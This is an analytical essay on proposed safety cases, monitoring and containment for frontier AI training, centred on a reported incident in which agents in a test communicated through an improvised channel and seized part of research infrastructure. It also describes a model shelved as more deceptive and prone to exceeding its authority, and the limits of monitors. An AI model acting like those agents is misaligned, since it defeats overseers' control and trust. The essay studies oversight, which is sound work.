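OpenAI paused some training in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues more generally that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their capabilities grow.

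The documentation would cover containment, live monitoring and training that discourages bad behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would repair faulty training tasks, penalise cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a deployed model would need a separate argument.

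OpenAI's guidelines are also meant to keep a training team from convincing itself that a run is safe. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that someone outside the team would have to write a dissenting report on the weaknesses of the safety case. Several senior leaders would review it, and each could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers would look for its cause by changing or removing parts of the training. Experiments of this kind could test OpenAI's explanation of the July attack.

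None of these measures requires understanding how the model works internally. Help Net Security describes monitoring classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, but these classifiers can work without anyone understanding that activity. If a dissenting report objected that they might miss a new kind of misbehaviour, the team could respond with more tests, but it would still be assuming that the classifiers would catch it.

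The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be far better than current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company had already introduced safety cases. It also said that frontier training should have no live internet access for now, because developers cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment.

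### Can audits and containment replace understanding?

The July incident lends support to the view that developers can manage a model's risks without being able to explain the model. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were already communicating through an improvised channel, but decided that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of part of the research infrastructure, and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later with some new restrictions. OpenAI could have kept the test switched off without a theory of generalisation or a map of the network.

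Ordinary controls also seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public products, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Behavioural tests can also stop a bad model before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after such tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. On this view, AI can be contained in the same way as dangerous viruses, which we contain without being able to predict everything they would do outside the laboratory.

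A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when agents influence one another. If 700 agents had each decided independently to join the attack, it would have left about seven. But only about 20 per cent of the group took part at first, and the share rose above 90 per cent within hours of one agent's breakthrough. One agent's failure can lead hundreds of others to join in, so the average failure rate of agents tested alone may be a poor guide to the risk from a group.

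Auditors also have to know what to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company first saw when its staff used a long-running model, because its existing evaluations had not captured them. The agents in the July attack likewise exploited weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had known about. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of its training environments. This is a sensible precaution, but their failure to escape is weak evidence that a more capable successor would also fail, since a model could get better at finding gaps by reading about them.

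OpenAI's leaders accept part of this argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities went far beyond what people can understand. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability threshold. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

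The proposal would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$ per token, or about 7 for Chinchilla. Perplexity is a doubtful measure of danger because a model can gain new skills without a noticeable change in its average loss. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

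Audits and containment are a reasonable substitute for understanding a model as long as people can check them without relying on the system they are meant to control. A locked network connection and a log that no agent can edit both meet this condition today. METR's investigation barely met it, because the only practical way to read what the agents had written was to ask another copy of a model that had taken part. With more capable systems, a developer who can neither interpret the model nor independently verify its monitors would have to restrict the model's access much more severely or delay training it.
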